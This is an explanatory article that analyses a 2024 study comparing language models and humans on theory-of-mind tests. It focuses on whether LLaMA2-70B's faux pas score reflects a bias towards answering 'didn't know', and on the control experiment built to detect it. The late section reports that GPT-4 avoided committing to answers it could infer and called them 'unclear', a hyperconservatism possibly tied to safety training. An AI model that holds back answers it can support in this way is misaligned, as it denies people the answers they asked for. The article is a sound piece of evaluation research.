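# James Strachan's analysis of LLaMA2's faux pas scores as a response bias

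## The faux pas test and LLaMA2's surprising score

Theory of mind is the ability to track what other people believe, know, want or feel. People use it all day, mostly without noticing. When a friend near a closed window says it is a bit hot, the listener infers that she would like the window open, even though she hasn't asked. Psychologists have devised dozens of tests of this ability since the term first appeared in 1978. Researchers have recently begun giving the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it.

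James Strachan, of the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, was first author of one such comparison, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature Human Behaviour in May 2024. The study gave five tests to three main models and to groups of people. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three models on most of the tests, beat the humans at recognizing faux pas. A follow-up experiment led Strachan and colleagues to suspect that this success was an illusion, and that LLaMA2-70B tended to answer that a speaker "didn't know", whatever the story implied.

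### Five tests, three models

The false belief test is the best known of the five. One character puts an object somewhere and leaves, a second character moves it, and the reader must predict where the first will look for it after returning. The irony test uses short stories that end in a remark, and the reader must tell whether the speaker meant it. In the hinting test, a character drops a hint, and a full answer explains both what the remark means and what the speaker wants the listener to do. In the strange stories test, the reader must explain why a character said or did something that is not literally true, such as in a lie or a misunderstanding. The faux pas test uses short stories in which a speaker offends someone without knowing or remembering a relevant fact, and four questions follow each story.

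Two of the three main models were OpenAI's GPT-4, then the company's most advanced, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The third, LLaMA2-70B, produced the paper's oddest result. It is the 70-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA2, which Meta released in 2023 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the trained network and run it. The first draft covered only the GPT models. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer objected that nobody could repeat the analysis exactly because OpenAI's models are closed and keep changing, and suggested adding LLaMA2.

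Each model took each test 15 times, each time in a new chat. Within a chat, the model received all the stories of one test in a row and could draw on earlier messages. Because nothing carried over between chats, Strachan and colleagues treated each chat as a separate participant. For comparison, they recruited about 50 people per test through the online platform Prolific, 250 in total, all native English speakers aged 18 to 70. (The study's often-quoted total of 1,907 participants includes people in the follow-up experiments.) Five experimenters scored the answers by hand, and where two had scored the same answers, they initially agreed more than 95% of the time.

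### Jill's curtains

Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues (1999) wrote the faux pas test, *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)*, for children, and researchers have used it to study autism. Strachan and colleagues used its ten faux pas stories. In the one they give as an example, Jill has just moved house and bought new curtains with her mother. She has only just hung them when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Jill asks whether Lisa likes the rest of the bedroom.

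To recognize the faux pas, a reader must represent two mental states that the story does not mention. Lisa does not know that she should not say this, because she does not know that the curtains are new, and Jill will feel hurt when she hears it. The reader has to use social knowledge (that it is rude to disparage what a friend has just picked out, and that best friends seldom mean to be cruel) to conclude that Lisa must have thought the curtains were old.

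Four questions follow the story:

1. Did someone say something that they should not have said? (Yes.)
2. What was it? (That the curtains are horrible.)
3. What had Jill just bought? (Curtains.)
4. Did Lisa know the curtains were new? (No.)

The first two questions test whether the reader noticed the offence and can identify the remark that caused it. The third differs from story to story and tests whether the reader paid attention and followed the plot. The fourth, the belief question, tests whether the reader understands that the speaker acted out of ignorance rather than malice. Under Baron-Cohen and colleagues' scoring rule, a child earns the point for a story only by answering all four correctly.

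Strachan and colleagues scored only the belief question. A plain "no" earned the point, and any other answer, including "it is unclear", earned nothing. They chose this question partly because it bears most directly on the speaker's state of mind, and partly because the four-part rule would have failed several people who understood the situation. These people had answered "no" to the first question because they did not want to blame a speaker for an honest mistake.

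Human readers do not all agree on the belief question either. For the curtains story, 92% of the human participants gave the expected answer. The first draft of the paper used a different example, in which Uncle Tom admires a pie his niece has made for him and says he loves every kind except apple, not realizing that hers is apple. Only 78% gave the expected answer there, and one of the journal's reviewers said they shared the models' hesitation, because Tom might have known the pie was apple and assumed that his family knew his tastes. Strachan and colleagues switched to the curtains story for that reason. A model can therefore score "above human level" on this test simply by giving the expected answer more uniformly than people do.

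### The scores

Earlier research gave little reason to expect a language model to do well on the faux pas test. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023) had tested 14 models on the same ten stories under the strict four-question rule. The best model passed four stories and ChatGPT passed three, while children aged 9 to 11 pass 8.2 on average.

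LLaMA2-70B answered the belief question correctly for every original story in 14 of its 15 sessions. The human average was around 90%, according to the summary in Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the model and the people were equal (P = 0.002). The effect size, r, was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.61. However, the 15 sessions are repeated samples from a single model, so the P value mostly reflects how consistent LLaMA2-70B was.

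LLaMA2's faux pas score is strange compared with the other results. The table compares each model with the human group, using results from Strachan and colleagues, and gives the effect size where the difference was significant.

| Test | LLaMA2-70B | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | level, near-perfect | level, near-perfect | level, near-perfect |
| Irony | below (0.70) | above (0.32) | below (0.64) |
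| Hinting | below (0.57) | above (0.32) | no significant difference |
| Strange stories | below (0.41) | above (0.60) | no significant difference |
| Faux pas | above (0.44) | below (0.55) | below (0.72) |

Humans and models all scored at ceiling on the false belief test, so it doesn't distinguish between them. LLaMA2-70B scored significantly below the human groups on irony, hinting and strange stories. It misjudged both sincere and ironic remarks, which suggests a general difficulty in telling the two apart. Yet it scored highest on the faux pas test, which requires fairly subtle reasoning about what a speaker knows and how a listener will feel.

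The GPT models show almost the reverse pattern. Faux pas was the only test on which GPT-4 did worse than people, mostly because it answered that the story did not give enough information to tell. GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on all but one of the faux pas stories. In Strachan and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 also scored well below the human group on irony, so they are a little generous to it when they write in their discussion that both GPT models failed only on faux pas.

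The study also tested two smaller LLaMA2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The paper's methods section mistakenly gives the three models' sizes in "tokens", or pieces of training text, but the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* gives them correctly. Faux pas scores rose with size, with the largest model about 5 percentage points ahead of the middle one and 25 ahead of the smallest. But the middle model trailed the largest by 30 points on hinting, 29 on false belief and 25 on strange stories. If the faux pas test drew on the same abilities as those three tests, it would be odd for a much weaker model to come so close on it. This is weak evidence, though, because the smaller models often repeated a question without answering it, and Strachan and colleagues doubted the quality of those data enough to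 keep them out of the main paper.

### Checks that the score survived

To check whether the unusual scoring had favoured LLaMA2-70B, Strachan and colleagues rescored the same answers under the original rule, which gives a point only when all four questions are answered correctly. The models' scores hardly changed, but the human scores dropped because some people had excused the speaker. One typical answer, "no he didn't say anything wrong because he didn't know", lost the point even though the person clearly understood that the speaker didn't know. LLaMA2-70B still outscored the human group (P = 0.006) by an estimated 13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 33 points. So the result does not depend on which scoring rule is used. The four-question rule gives the less fair comparison, since some people lost points under it by reading "should not have said" as a question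 about guilt.

One story needed special treatment under either rule. In it, a girl called Alice, who has won a competition, commiserates with a rival who has not yet heard the results, then notices her confusion and backs off. When she spoke, Alice did not realise that the rival hadn't heard, but a moment later she evidently did. People and models both gave answers along these lines when asked whether she realised, and Strachan and colleagues accepted "yes" as well as "no" for this story. Leaving it out did not change the overall pattern.

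LLaMA2-70B might also have learned the pattern of the test as it went along, since all the stories in a session were presented in one chat. In that case, its early answers should have been worse than its later ones. Strachan and colleagues looked for such a trend across the original stories and found none for LLaMA2-70B (the estimated slope was 0.00). The model made so few errors that a trend could hardly have appeared, but this also means that it was answering correctly from the start. GPT-3.5 did get worse as the faux pas test went on. The decline disappeared when Strachan and colleagues reran its test with the stories shuffled, so it probably occurred because some of the later stories were harder for GPT-3.5.

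The ten original stories date from 1999 and are available online, so they may well have been in the model's training text. To check for memorisation, Strachan and colleagues wrote five new stories with the same logic but different people, places and objects. LLaMA2-70B did not do significantly worse on them. Since a non-significant result can mean there was too little data, they also calculated a Bayes factor (BF10), which measures how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. Values below 1 favour no difference. The Bayes factor for LLaMA2-70B was 0.43, so the data were a bit more than twice as likely if the old and new stories were equally easy for it, which is only mild support. The new stories were not unusually hard, since people found them slightly easier than the old ones.

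A clear fall in the score would have been strong evidence that the model had memorised the originals, but the absence of a fall is much harder to interpret, as Strachan and colleagues concede in their methods section. On the hinting test or the strange stories, each new story needs a new answer in the model's own words, so a memorised one will not fit. The faux pas stories are far more regular. Someone owns, makes or is something, a second person who seems unaware of it makes a disparaging remark, and the last question is whether that person knew. Stories with this structure are open to what psychologists call a "Clever Hans" solution, after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues. One of the journal's reviewers made a similar complaint about the new false belief stories, arguing that they stuck closely to the old formula and that changing Sally to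 Wally does not make a new test. A model with a shortcut for the ten old faux pas stories could use it on the five new ones, because they have the same structure and the expected answer to the belief question is always "no".

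## How a fixed answer can pass, and the experiment built to detect it

All fifteen stories that the models received contain a faux pas, so the right answer to the belief question is always "no". A model could answer "no" without using the story and get a perfect score. Strachan and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for LLaMA2-70B's result.

### A perfect score without reading

Suppose a responder answers "didn't know" with probability q, whatever the story. Its expected score on the faux pas test is then q, whether or not it understands the stories. If it gives that answer half the time, it scores 50% on average, and if it always does, it scores 100%.

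A responder that uses the story should answer "didn't know" more often when the story suggests that the speaker didn't know than when it suggests that the speaker did. A careful reader might give that answer 95% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. A responder that favors "didn't know" regardless of the story might give it 95% of the time in both cases. The two responders would each score 95% on the faux pas test, because it has no stories in which the speaker knew.

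A fixed leaning would fit LLaMA2-70B's record well. If a responder gives its favored answer with probability q = 0.99, independently for each story, it gets all ten original stories right in about 90% of sessions (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). We would then expect 13 or 14 perfect sessions out of 15, and LLaMA2-70B had 14. A model that understood nearly every story would produce the same record, so we can't tell from the score whether LLaMA2-70B understood the stories or had a fixed leaning.

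The earlier checks can't detect a fixed answer either, because it works equally well on new and old stories, and at the start and end of a session. The four-question rule is a little more demanding, but a responder can still pass it without working out what Lisa knew. The answer to the first question is always "yes", and the answer to the belief question is always "no". The two questions in between depend on the story, but a responder can answer them by picking out the rudest remark and looking up a fact, such as what Jill bought.

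The GPT models' results had the same problem. Strachan and colleagues had already given them a reworded version, the faux pas likelihood test, which asks whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. GPT-4 got every story right, but the correct answer was again the same every time.

In their reply to the reviewers, published by Nature Human Behaviour, Strachan and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans-type effect". Hans was a horse that seemed to answer questions but was picking up cues from the people around him. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed this in 1907 by having people ask questions whose answers they didn't know themselves, and Hans began to fail. A responder with a fixed answer doesn't need cues, but the same kind of test can detect it, using questions on which the shortcut and the real ability give different answers.

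### Control stories in earlier faux pas tests

The original children's test already contained such questions. Baron-Cohen and colleagues wrote ten control stories, in which nobody commits a faux pas, and shuffled them with the ten faux pas stories. Many of the controls closely mirror a faux pas story. In the counterpart to Jill's curtains, Michelle has just moved house and bought a new rug, and her best friend Samantha says "your new rug is just like my new one". The belief question is whether Samantha knew the rug was new, and this time the answer is yes.

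Baron-Cohen and colleagues give no answer key for the belief questions, but on a plain reading the answer is "yes" in about four of the ten control stories. A child earns the point for a control story only by recognizing that nobody said anything wrong and answering the comprehension and belief questions correctly. So a child who always answered "no" to the belief question would lose about four of the ten points, and a child who saw a faux pas in every story would lose all ten.

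Strachan and colleagues used only the faux pas stories. Their statement that "the faux pas test includes only items where a faux pas occurs" is true of their version but not of the test Baron-Cohen and colleagues designed. They could have caught a crude version of the problem early by keeping the control stories.

Control stories don't always expose a fixed answer, though. Stone and Baron-Cohen's *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Adult Version)* (1998) also has ten faux pas stories and ten controls. The controls are mostly about small mishaps and surprises. In one, John tries to pay for petrol with a card that the machine rejects, and the belief question is whether he knew, when he handed it over, that the machine wouldn't take it. On a plain reading, the answer to the belief question is "no" in this story, the other nine controls, and all ten faux pas stories. The controls would expose someone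 who thinks that every story contains an awkward remark, but a responder that always answered "didn't know" would get 20 out of 20 on the belief question.

Shapira and colleagues kept the children's control stories when they tested language models in 2023, and one model appeared to give a fixed answer. Flan-T5-large, a small open model from Google, correctly answered that someone had said something wrong in 90% of the faux pas stories. It scored zero on the control stories, where the right answer was that nobody had. If Shapira and colleagues had used only faux pas stories, Flan-T5-large would have looked like the best of the six models in their results table on that question.

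Their results are less informative about the belief question. A responder that always answered "no" would score 100% on the faux pas stories and about 60% on the controls, but a mediocre reader might also get 60% on the controls. None of the six models scored above 70% on the belief question in the faux pas stories, so none always answered "no". The controls also differ from the faux pas stories in characters and details, not just in what the speaker knew. A cleaner test would change only the story's evidence about what the speaker knew.

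### Two reviewers' requests

Strachan and colleagues added the test for fixed answers during peer review. Their first manuscript, *Testing Theory of Mind in GPT Models and Humans*, had no control for them. Nature Human Behaviour sent them three reviews on 6 October 2023. Reviewer 1's request led them to include LLaMA2. Reviewer 2 found it odd that the right answer on the faux pas test always seemed to be the same, and suggested using stories where it is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no".

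Reviewer 2 was worried about a bias in the other direction, towards "yes". The reviewer had asked GPT-4 fifteen times whether someone in the story had said something they shouldn't have, but gave it no story and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes". It did the same when the reviewer asked, again with no story, whether it was more likely that a character knew a certain fact.

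Strachan and colleagues replied that a bias towards "yes" couldn't explain their results. They had scored only the belief question, where the right answer is "no", and just 2 of the GPT models' 349 wrong answers were "yes". The reviewer's second experiment also relied on a figure in the manuscript that had mistakenly cut the likelihood question short. The full question offers two options ("knew or did not know"), so "yes" doesn't answer it.

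But they accepted the broader point, and saw a "deeper concern" that the reviewer had not raised. A model that tended to answer "didn't know" would seem to understand faux pas when it didn't. By then they also had LLaMA2-70B's scores, which were excellent on faux pas and poor on most other tests, and they told Reviewer 1 that the contrast with GPT-4 had motivated the new experiment. They had this control partly by luck, because Reviewer 1 had asked for LLaMA2 for reproducibility and nobody seems to have expected it to outperform people on any test.

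### Six stories with three endings

The new experiment, the belief likelihood test, uses six stories that Strachan and colleagues wrote for the purpose. Each has three endings, which differ only in the speaker's final remark. In the example in the paper, Michael was an awkward boy at high school who spent his time alone writing poetry. He became much more confident after leaving. At his ten-year reunion he meets Amanda, who had been in his English class, and over drinks she says something to him:

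- In the faux pas variant, she describes an awkward boy from her English class who wrote poetry, and hopes that he isn't there tonight. She evidently hasn't recognized Michael.
- In the neutral variant, she asks, "Do you know where the bar is?" This gives no clue either way.
- In the knowledge-implied variant, she asks, "Do you still write poetry?" She could hardly ask this unless she remembered him.

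The same four questions follow every ending. The last is whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was her old classmate. Since everything before her remark is identical, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the remark.

The hints vary in strength across the full set of stories in Strachan and colleagues' supplement. In one knowledge-implied ending, Ann turns down an invitation to a new restaurant because she doesn't want "your parents" to assume that she and Jim are dating, which makes it obvious that she knows his parents own the place. In another, Matt looks forward to indulging his sweet tooth at Christmas, which is meant to suggest that he knows his sister has bought him sweets, but he might just like Christmas food.

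The neutral endings don't always make both answers equally likely. In one story, a café worker, Emma, switches off the radio during a song by Gareth, a singer whose only hit was decades ago, and tells him about a deal on pastries. Most readers would probably guess that she doesn't know who he is. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether answers shift relative to the neutral variant than whether they split evenly there.

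Six stories, each with three endings, make 18 items. Each model answered each item 15 times, which gives 90 answers per variant and 270 per model. Every answer came from a separate chat, as Reviewer 1 had suggested, so that a model could not compare one ending with another. The human participants were new recruits, at least 50 per item, and each read one story with one ending. The paper gives their total as 900, although its counts for the three variants add up to 904.

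Strachan and colleagues coded "didn't know" as −1, "unsure" as 0 and "knew" as +1, then averaged the codes, so a score near −1 means that nearly all the answers were "didn't know". About 2.5% of the human answers, such as "yes" or "not really", didn't fit the question. The researchers counted affirmative ones as "knew" and negative ones as "didn't know".

If a responder infers the speaker's state of mind from the story, it should answer "didn't know" more often in the faux pas variant, and "knew" more often in the knowledge-implied variant, than it does in the neutral variant. Strachan and colleagues use "infer" for any reasoning that derives a conclusion from premises, without assuming that a model does this as a person would.

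A responder with a fixed leaning should score about the same in every variant. If it answers "didn't know" with probability q and "knew" the rest of the time, its expected average is (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. With q at 0.9, that is −0.8 whether Amanda insulted Michael, asked for the bar or asked about his poetry. About 81 of the 90 answers in each variant would be "didn't know", and the variants would differ only by chance.

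A responder's answers might also shift in only one direction. For example, it might treat an insult as a sign of ignorance and otherwise ignore the speaker's remark. It would then distinguish the faux pas variant from the neutral one, but not the neutral variant from the knowledge-implied one, which is why the test needs all three endings. Strachan and colleagues decided to treat such a partial shift, too, as a sign of a bias or a rule of thumb.

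### How people and the GPT models answered

An average score of 0 could mean that every answer was "unsure" or that half were "knew" and half "didn't know", so Strachan and colleagues tested the counts of each answer. They used chi-square tests, which measure how far two sets of counts depart from those expected if both came from the same mix of answers. For each group, they compared the faux pas and knowledge-implied variants each with the neutral one, and they corrected the P values because they ran eight tests.

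A chi-square value also grows with the number of answers, and humans gave about 300 answers per variant, compared with 90 from each model. The table therefore includes Cramér's V in brackets, a standard measure of the size of a difference, calculated here from the published figures. It runs from 0 (the same mix of answers) to 1 (completely different).

| Group | Faux pas against neutral | Knowledge-implied against neutral | "Unsure" in the faux pas, neutral and knowledge-implied variants |
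|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56.2, P < 0.001 (0.30) | 143, P < 0.001 (0.49) | 4%, 9%, 0% |
| GPT-4 | 109, P < 0.001 (0.78) | 18.1, P < 0.001 (0.32) | 7%, 47%, 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.44, P = 0.007 (0.22) | 21.5, P < 0.001 (0.35) | 0%, 0%, 0% |

People were more likely to answer "didn't know" after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, and more likely to answer "knew" after a remark that implied knowledge. The shift towards "knew" was larger, but both were in the direction expected if the endings work as intended.

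GPT-4 also shifted in both directions. Part of its very large difference between the faux pas and neutral variants comes from a change in the number of "unsure" answers, because a chi-square test picks up any change in the mix of answers. GPT-4 gave 42 unsure answers out of 90 in the neutral variant and only 6 in the faux pas variant. It gave unsure answers far more often than people did, even though the question asked only which explanation was more likely. But it gave them most often when the speaker's remark offered no clue, which is reasonable. A responder that ignored the story could not have produced that pattern.

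GPT-3.5 always picked one of the two explanations rather than "unsure", even when Amanda had only asked about the bar. Its answers still shifted in both directions as the story changed. GPT-3.5 had scored close to zero on nearly all the original faux pas stories, so its low score there didn't mean that its answers were insensitive to the story.

GPT-3.5 did show something like the bias that Reviewer 2 had predicted, but on a different question. When asked whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have, it answered "yes" for 71% of the neutral endings and 88% of the knowledge-implied ones. The human figures were 19% and 30%. GPT-4 came very close to these, with 15% and 28%, although it had nearly always answered "yes" when Reviewer 2 gave it no story. In the faux pas variant, both GPT models always answered "yes", compared with 84% of people.

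The results from people and the GPT models show that the control can be passed. The endings are generally clear enough to shift answers in both directions, even for a fairly weak model that leans strongly toward one answer on another question. Strachan and colleagues therefore could not easily attribute LLaMA2-70B's shift in only one direction to the stories.

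## How LLaMA2 answered, and how strong the evidence of bias is

LLaMA2-70B answered "didn't know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark (chi-square 20.20, P = 2.81 × 10^-5). Strachan and colleagues found no significant difference between its answers after neutral remarks and after knowledge-implied ones, such as "Do you still write poetry?" (chi-square 1.80, P = 0.180).

Cramér's V, calculated from these values, is 0.34 for the faux pas shift and 0.10 for the knowledge-implied shift, compared with 0.22 and 0.35 for GPT-3.5. So LLaMA2-70B's answers shifted more than GPT-3.5's in response to a faux pas, and much less in response to a hint that the speaker knew.

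Like GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-70B never answered "unsure". The article's text doesn't report how often the model picked each of the two explanations, but a figure shows the counts as circles of different sizes. The answers are in the study's public repository.

The counts matter because a chi-square value doesn't show which answer is more common. A model that answered "knew" most of the time in all three variants could produce the same two values without any bias towards attributing ignorance. LLaMA2-70B's other results do suggest that it tends to answer "didn't know". It was nearly perfect on the original test, and in their reply to the reviewers, published by Nature Human Behaviour, the researchers describe its performance on the faux pas likelihood test as high too. But every story in those two tests contains an offence, so the results don't show which answer the model tends to give when nobody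 has been rude.

The wording of the question may also have contributed. In all six stories, the belief question lists the options as "knew or didn't know", in that order. A model that tends to pick the last option it reads would lean towards "didn't know" regardless of what the story implies about the speaker's knowledge. The order of the options couldn't explain the original score, because the original question ("Did Lisa know the curtains were new?") doesn't list two options.

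### An offence in every story

LLaMA2-70B's answers to the first question were more clearly biased. It answered "yes" when asked whether someone had said something they should not have said, for all three endings of all six stories. It did so even for neutral endings, such as one where Sophie tells a colleague that her alarm clock broke that morning and she needs a new one, or one where Ann can't come to dinner because she is going to the cinema with her sister. GPT-3.5 also reported far too many offences, but it sometimes answered correctly that nobody had said anything wrong.

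The questions may have encouraged this. The model received all four together with the story, and the second one, "What did they say that they should not have said?", assumes that somebody said something wrong. A model that follows this assumption will report an offence even in a request for directions. People saw the same questions but mostly did not make this mistake.

LLaMA2-70B's constant "yes" also means that its success on the first question of the original test is no evidence that it could tell an offensive remark from a harmless one. The four-question rule, under which it still outscored people, was therefore a weaker check than it seemed.

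A false report of an offence could also have influenced the answer to the belief question, because each part of a language model's reply depends on what it has already written. Before LLaMA2-70B reached the belief question, it had probably written that Amanda shouldn't have asked about the bar. If it had learned that people who say the wrong thing usually do so out of ignorance, "didn't know" would be a natural continuation.

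But this can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA2-70B reported an offence after every ending, and its answers still differed between the faux pas and neutral variants. Something else in the remark must have affected them, such as how insulting the words were or what they implied about the speaker's knowledge.

### What the two comparisons can support

The first comparison shows that LLaMA2-70B's answers depended at least partly on the final remark. If the model had ignored the story, a difference this large would turn up less than once in 30,000 experiments.

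The second comparison is much less conclusive. Strachan and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 0.56, which favours "no difference" by about 1.8 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should end up about 64% confident that there was no difference. Statisticians usually treat a ratio below 3 to 1 as weak evidence.

LLaMA2-70B may therefore have shifted a little towards "knew". If the small difference in its answers was in the expected direction, and if we treat all the answers as independent, the data are compatible with a Cramér's V of up to about 0.24. That would be a real shift, though weaker than GPT-3.5's 0.35.

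### Six stories, fifteen times each

The answers are not fully independent, however, because each variant's 90 answers come from putting six items to the model 15 times each. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against analysing a model's repeated responses as if they came from separate participants, a mistake known as pseudoreplication. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), answers from fresh chats may be independent draws from one model's range of possible outputs, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are.

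We can test whether LLaMA2-70B ignores the remarks in these six stories by sampling its answers repeatedly, so the case against a wholly fixed answer stands. But we need more stories to learn how it would respond to others of the same kind, because asking about the same six again adds little.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for the size of the problem. The design effect is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. With 15 answers per item:

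| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | What 90 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | about 38 |
| 0.5 | 8 | about 11 |
| 1 | 15 | 6 |

The article doesn't report ρ, but it is probably well above zero. Strachan and colleagues ran LLaMA2-70B at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model favour its more likely words and so give more similar answers to the same question.

A rough correction divides the chi-square value by the design effect. LLaMA2-70B's faux pas shift would then stay significant at the 5% level unless ρ was above about 0.3, while GPT-3.5's would stop being significant at a ρ of about 0.09. So on this comparison the evidence is stronger for LLaMA2-70B than for GPT-3.5, which the researchers credit with using information in the story. The correction ignores that each story appears in all three variants and that the researchers ran eight tests.

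If fewer of the answers were independent, there would be even less reason to believe that answers to the neutral and knowledge-implied endings did not differ. When the same items appear in several conditions, Lin recommends comparing paired averages for each item, which here would leave six pairs. Even if all six shifted in the same direction, a sign test, which counts only the direction of each shift, would give P = 0.03. A test with six stories could detect a large and consistent effect, but it could not rule out a small one.

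### Insults and ignorance

Another problem is that the faux pas endings differ from the other endings in two ways: the speaker seems not to know something, and the remark is rude. In the full set of stories, which Strachan and colleagues print in their supplement, all six faux pas endings disparage someone or something. Amanda hopes the awkward boy isn't there, Olivia's son says his mother has no taste, Sophie calls a car the ugliest she has ever seen, Ann says the restaurant's food was terrible, Matt calls sweets an unimaginative present, and Emma says she hates the song. None of the neutral or knowledge-implied endings is a comparable insult.

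A model that treats an insult as a sign of the speaker's ignorance, and otherwise gives its default answer, would show the same one-sided shift as LLaMA2-70B. It would also score very well on the original test.

To separate rudeness from ignorance, the experiment would need an ending in which the speaker knows and is rude anyway. Amanda might say, "You're the awkward boy who wrote poetry. I was hoping you wouldn't come." Anyone who followed the story would see that she recognized Michael, but a model that links insults with ignorance would still answer "didn't know". A harmless remark that reveals ignorance would also help, such as "I don't think we've met. Did you go to this school?" This explanation is an inference from the published stories, and the experiment included neither ending.

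Linking insults to ignorance would be a reasonable rule. The original test relies on a very similar one, since readers are supposed to infer that Lisa wouldn't knowingly insult her best friend's new curtains. When GPT-4 chose "didn't know" for every story in the faux pas likelihood test, Strachan and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had identified an unintentional offence as more likely than a deliberate insult. They suspect that a bias or heuristic "unrelated to the story content" is behind partial shifts, but a rule linking insults to ignorance does use the content of the remark, if crudely.

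LLaMA2-70B may also have reasoned about what the speakers knew, but poorly. Most of the knowledge-implied endings are hints. Sophie says she would "love to go for a ride after work", and the reader must infer that she means Jeremy's new car and so knows it is his. Olivia's son says he would love a portrait of himself, which suggests that he knows Laura painted his mother's. LLaMA2-70B scored well below people on the hinting test, while GPT-3.5 scored about the same as people. So we can't expect LLaMA2-70B to have picked up the clues just because GPT-3.5 did. It may have missed them because they were subtle, yet still noticed the faux pas, where the insults were blunt.

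The three explanations make different predictions, including for the missing ending:

| Explanation | Faux pas against neutral | Knowledge-implied against neutral | Insult from a speaker who plainly knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | no shift | no shift | same answers as for neutral |
| Link between insults and ignorance | towards "didn't know" | no shift | "didn't know" |
| Weak inference with a leaning | towards "didn't know" | small shift or none | towards "knew", if the clue is obvious enough |

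LLaMA2-70B's results rule out only the fixed-answer explanation. The other two fit the results, and both could be partly true. Under either one, the model could have a bias towards attributing ignorance, and default to that answer when it finds no insult or misses the hint.

### How firmly the authors put it

Strachan and colleagues describe this result with varying confidence. In the abstract, they state that LLaMA2's superiority on faux pas "was illusory" and hedge only the cause, "possibly reflecting a bias towards attributing ignorance". In the discussion, they hedge the first claim too, writing that the result raises "the concern" that the perfect performance "may be illusory".

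In their replies to the reviewers, which Nature Human Behaviour published with the article, the researchers made stronger claims in places. In the first round, they told Reviewer 1 that the result indicated "a possible response bias or 'Clever Hans' type explanation", and Reviewer 2 that LLaMA2-70B's responses "do not reflect a true sensitivity" to how likely each explanation was. In the second round, they wrote that its responses "fail to integrate information", although in the same sentence they said only that its perfect score "may be an illusion of understanding".

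The cautious versions fit the data best. "Fail to integrate information" is too strong, because the endings differed only in the final remark, and LLaMA2-70B's answers changed significantly when that remark was a faux pas. The abstract's "was illusory" is also too strong for a Bayes factor of 0.56. The experiment did establish that a high faux pas score is poor evidence of theory of mind in this model, since at least one simple rule would produce both the score and the pattern in the control.

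Later accounts sometimes omit this caution. Lin, for example, writes that the control revealed "a rigid heuristic—attributing ignorance regardless of context". But LLaMA2-70B's answers did depend on context, because it attributed ignorance at different rates after a faux pas and after a neutral remark.

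## Why the authors examined good scores as well as poor ones

In their last reply to Reviewer 2, which Nature Human Behaviour published with the article, Strachan and colleagues explained why they investigated LLaMA2-70B's success. The reviewer had asked whether people and models that get a question wrong do so in the same way. The researchers agreed that this was important, but said the same question applies to correct answers: "why do they get it wrong (or right)?"

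In that reply, they say they designed both the faux pas likelihood test and the belief likelihood test to find the reasons behind successes and failures. The dates suggest that this aim developed in stages. They gave the GPT models the faux pas likelihood test in April and May 2023 to explain a failure. They ran the belief likelihood test in October and November, after the reviews had arrived. Their first draft checked good scores for memorization and learning within a session, but not for a fixed answer.

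### Why GPT-4 failed the belief question

GPT-4 could tell that Jill would be hurt by the remark about her curtains. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it answered that this was "unclear from the story". Nearly all of the GPT models' wrong answers were of this kind, while people almost never answered this way. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Failure of inference.** The model can't work out the speaker's state of mind, perhaps because this takes social knowledge that the story leaves out. It should then be unable to offer "didn't know" as a plausible answer, however the question is worded.
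- **Buridan's ass.** The name comes from a philosophers' donkey that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay. The model can think of the right explanation but doesn't rank it above the others, so it should present several as equally likely.
- **Hyperconservatism.** The model recognizes ignorance as the likeliest explanation but avoids committing to it. It should then choose "didn't know" when the question asks only which explanation is more likely.

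The original answers were inconclusive. Some mentioned ignorance as one possibility among several, which would fit the Buridan's ass explanation, but the scores barely improved when Strachan and colleagues gave credit to every answer that mentioned ignorance.

The faux pas likelihood test used the same fifteen stories with a new belief question. For example, it asked whether Richard was more likely to have remembered or not remembered that James had given him a toy aeroplane, instead of simply asking whether he remembered. GPT-4 judged ignorance more likely for every story in all 15 sessions. GPT-3.5 needed a follow-up question for about 3% of the items and failed to recognize the faux pas in about 9%, but it still did far better than on the original test.

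A model that found the explanations equally plausible would be unlikely to choose the same one 225 times in a row, so GPT-4's result counts against the Buridan's ass explanation. The evidence against a failure of inference comes mainly from the belief likelihood test, where GPT-4's answers shifted in both directions.

Reviewer 2 objected that an overly cautious model should also fail the hinting test, which requires inferring something the speaker never says outright. Strachan and colleagues replied that the hinting test invites speculation, whereas the faux pas test requires the model to speculate and then commit to a conclusion. This explains part of the difference. But the irony test also requires a commitment, since the reader must say whether the speaker believed the remark, and GPT-4 did better than people on it. The irony stories may contain stronger clues.

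The cause of the caution is also uncertain. Strachan and colleagues suggest that it may come from OpenAI's training to stop its models making things up, but they could not test this on a closed model. Reviewer 3 was more confident and attributed the whole problem to safety training.

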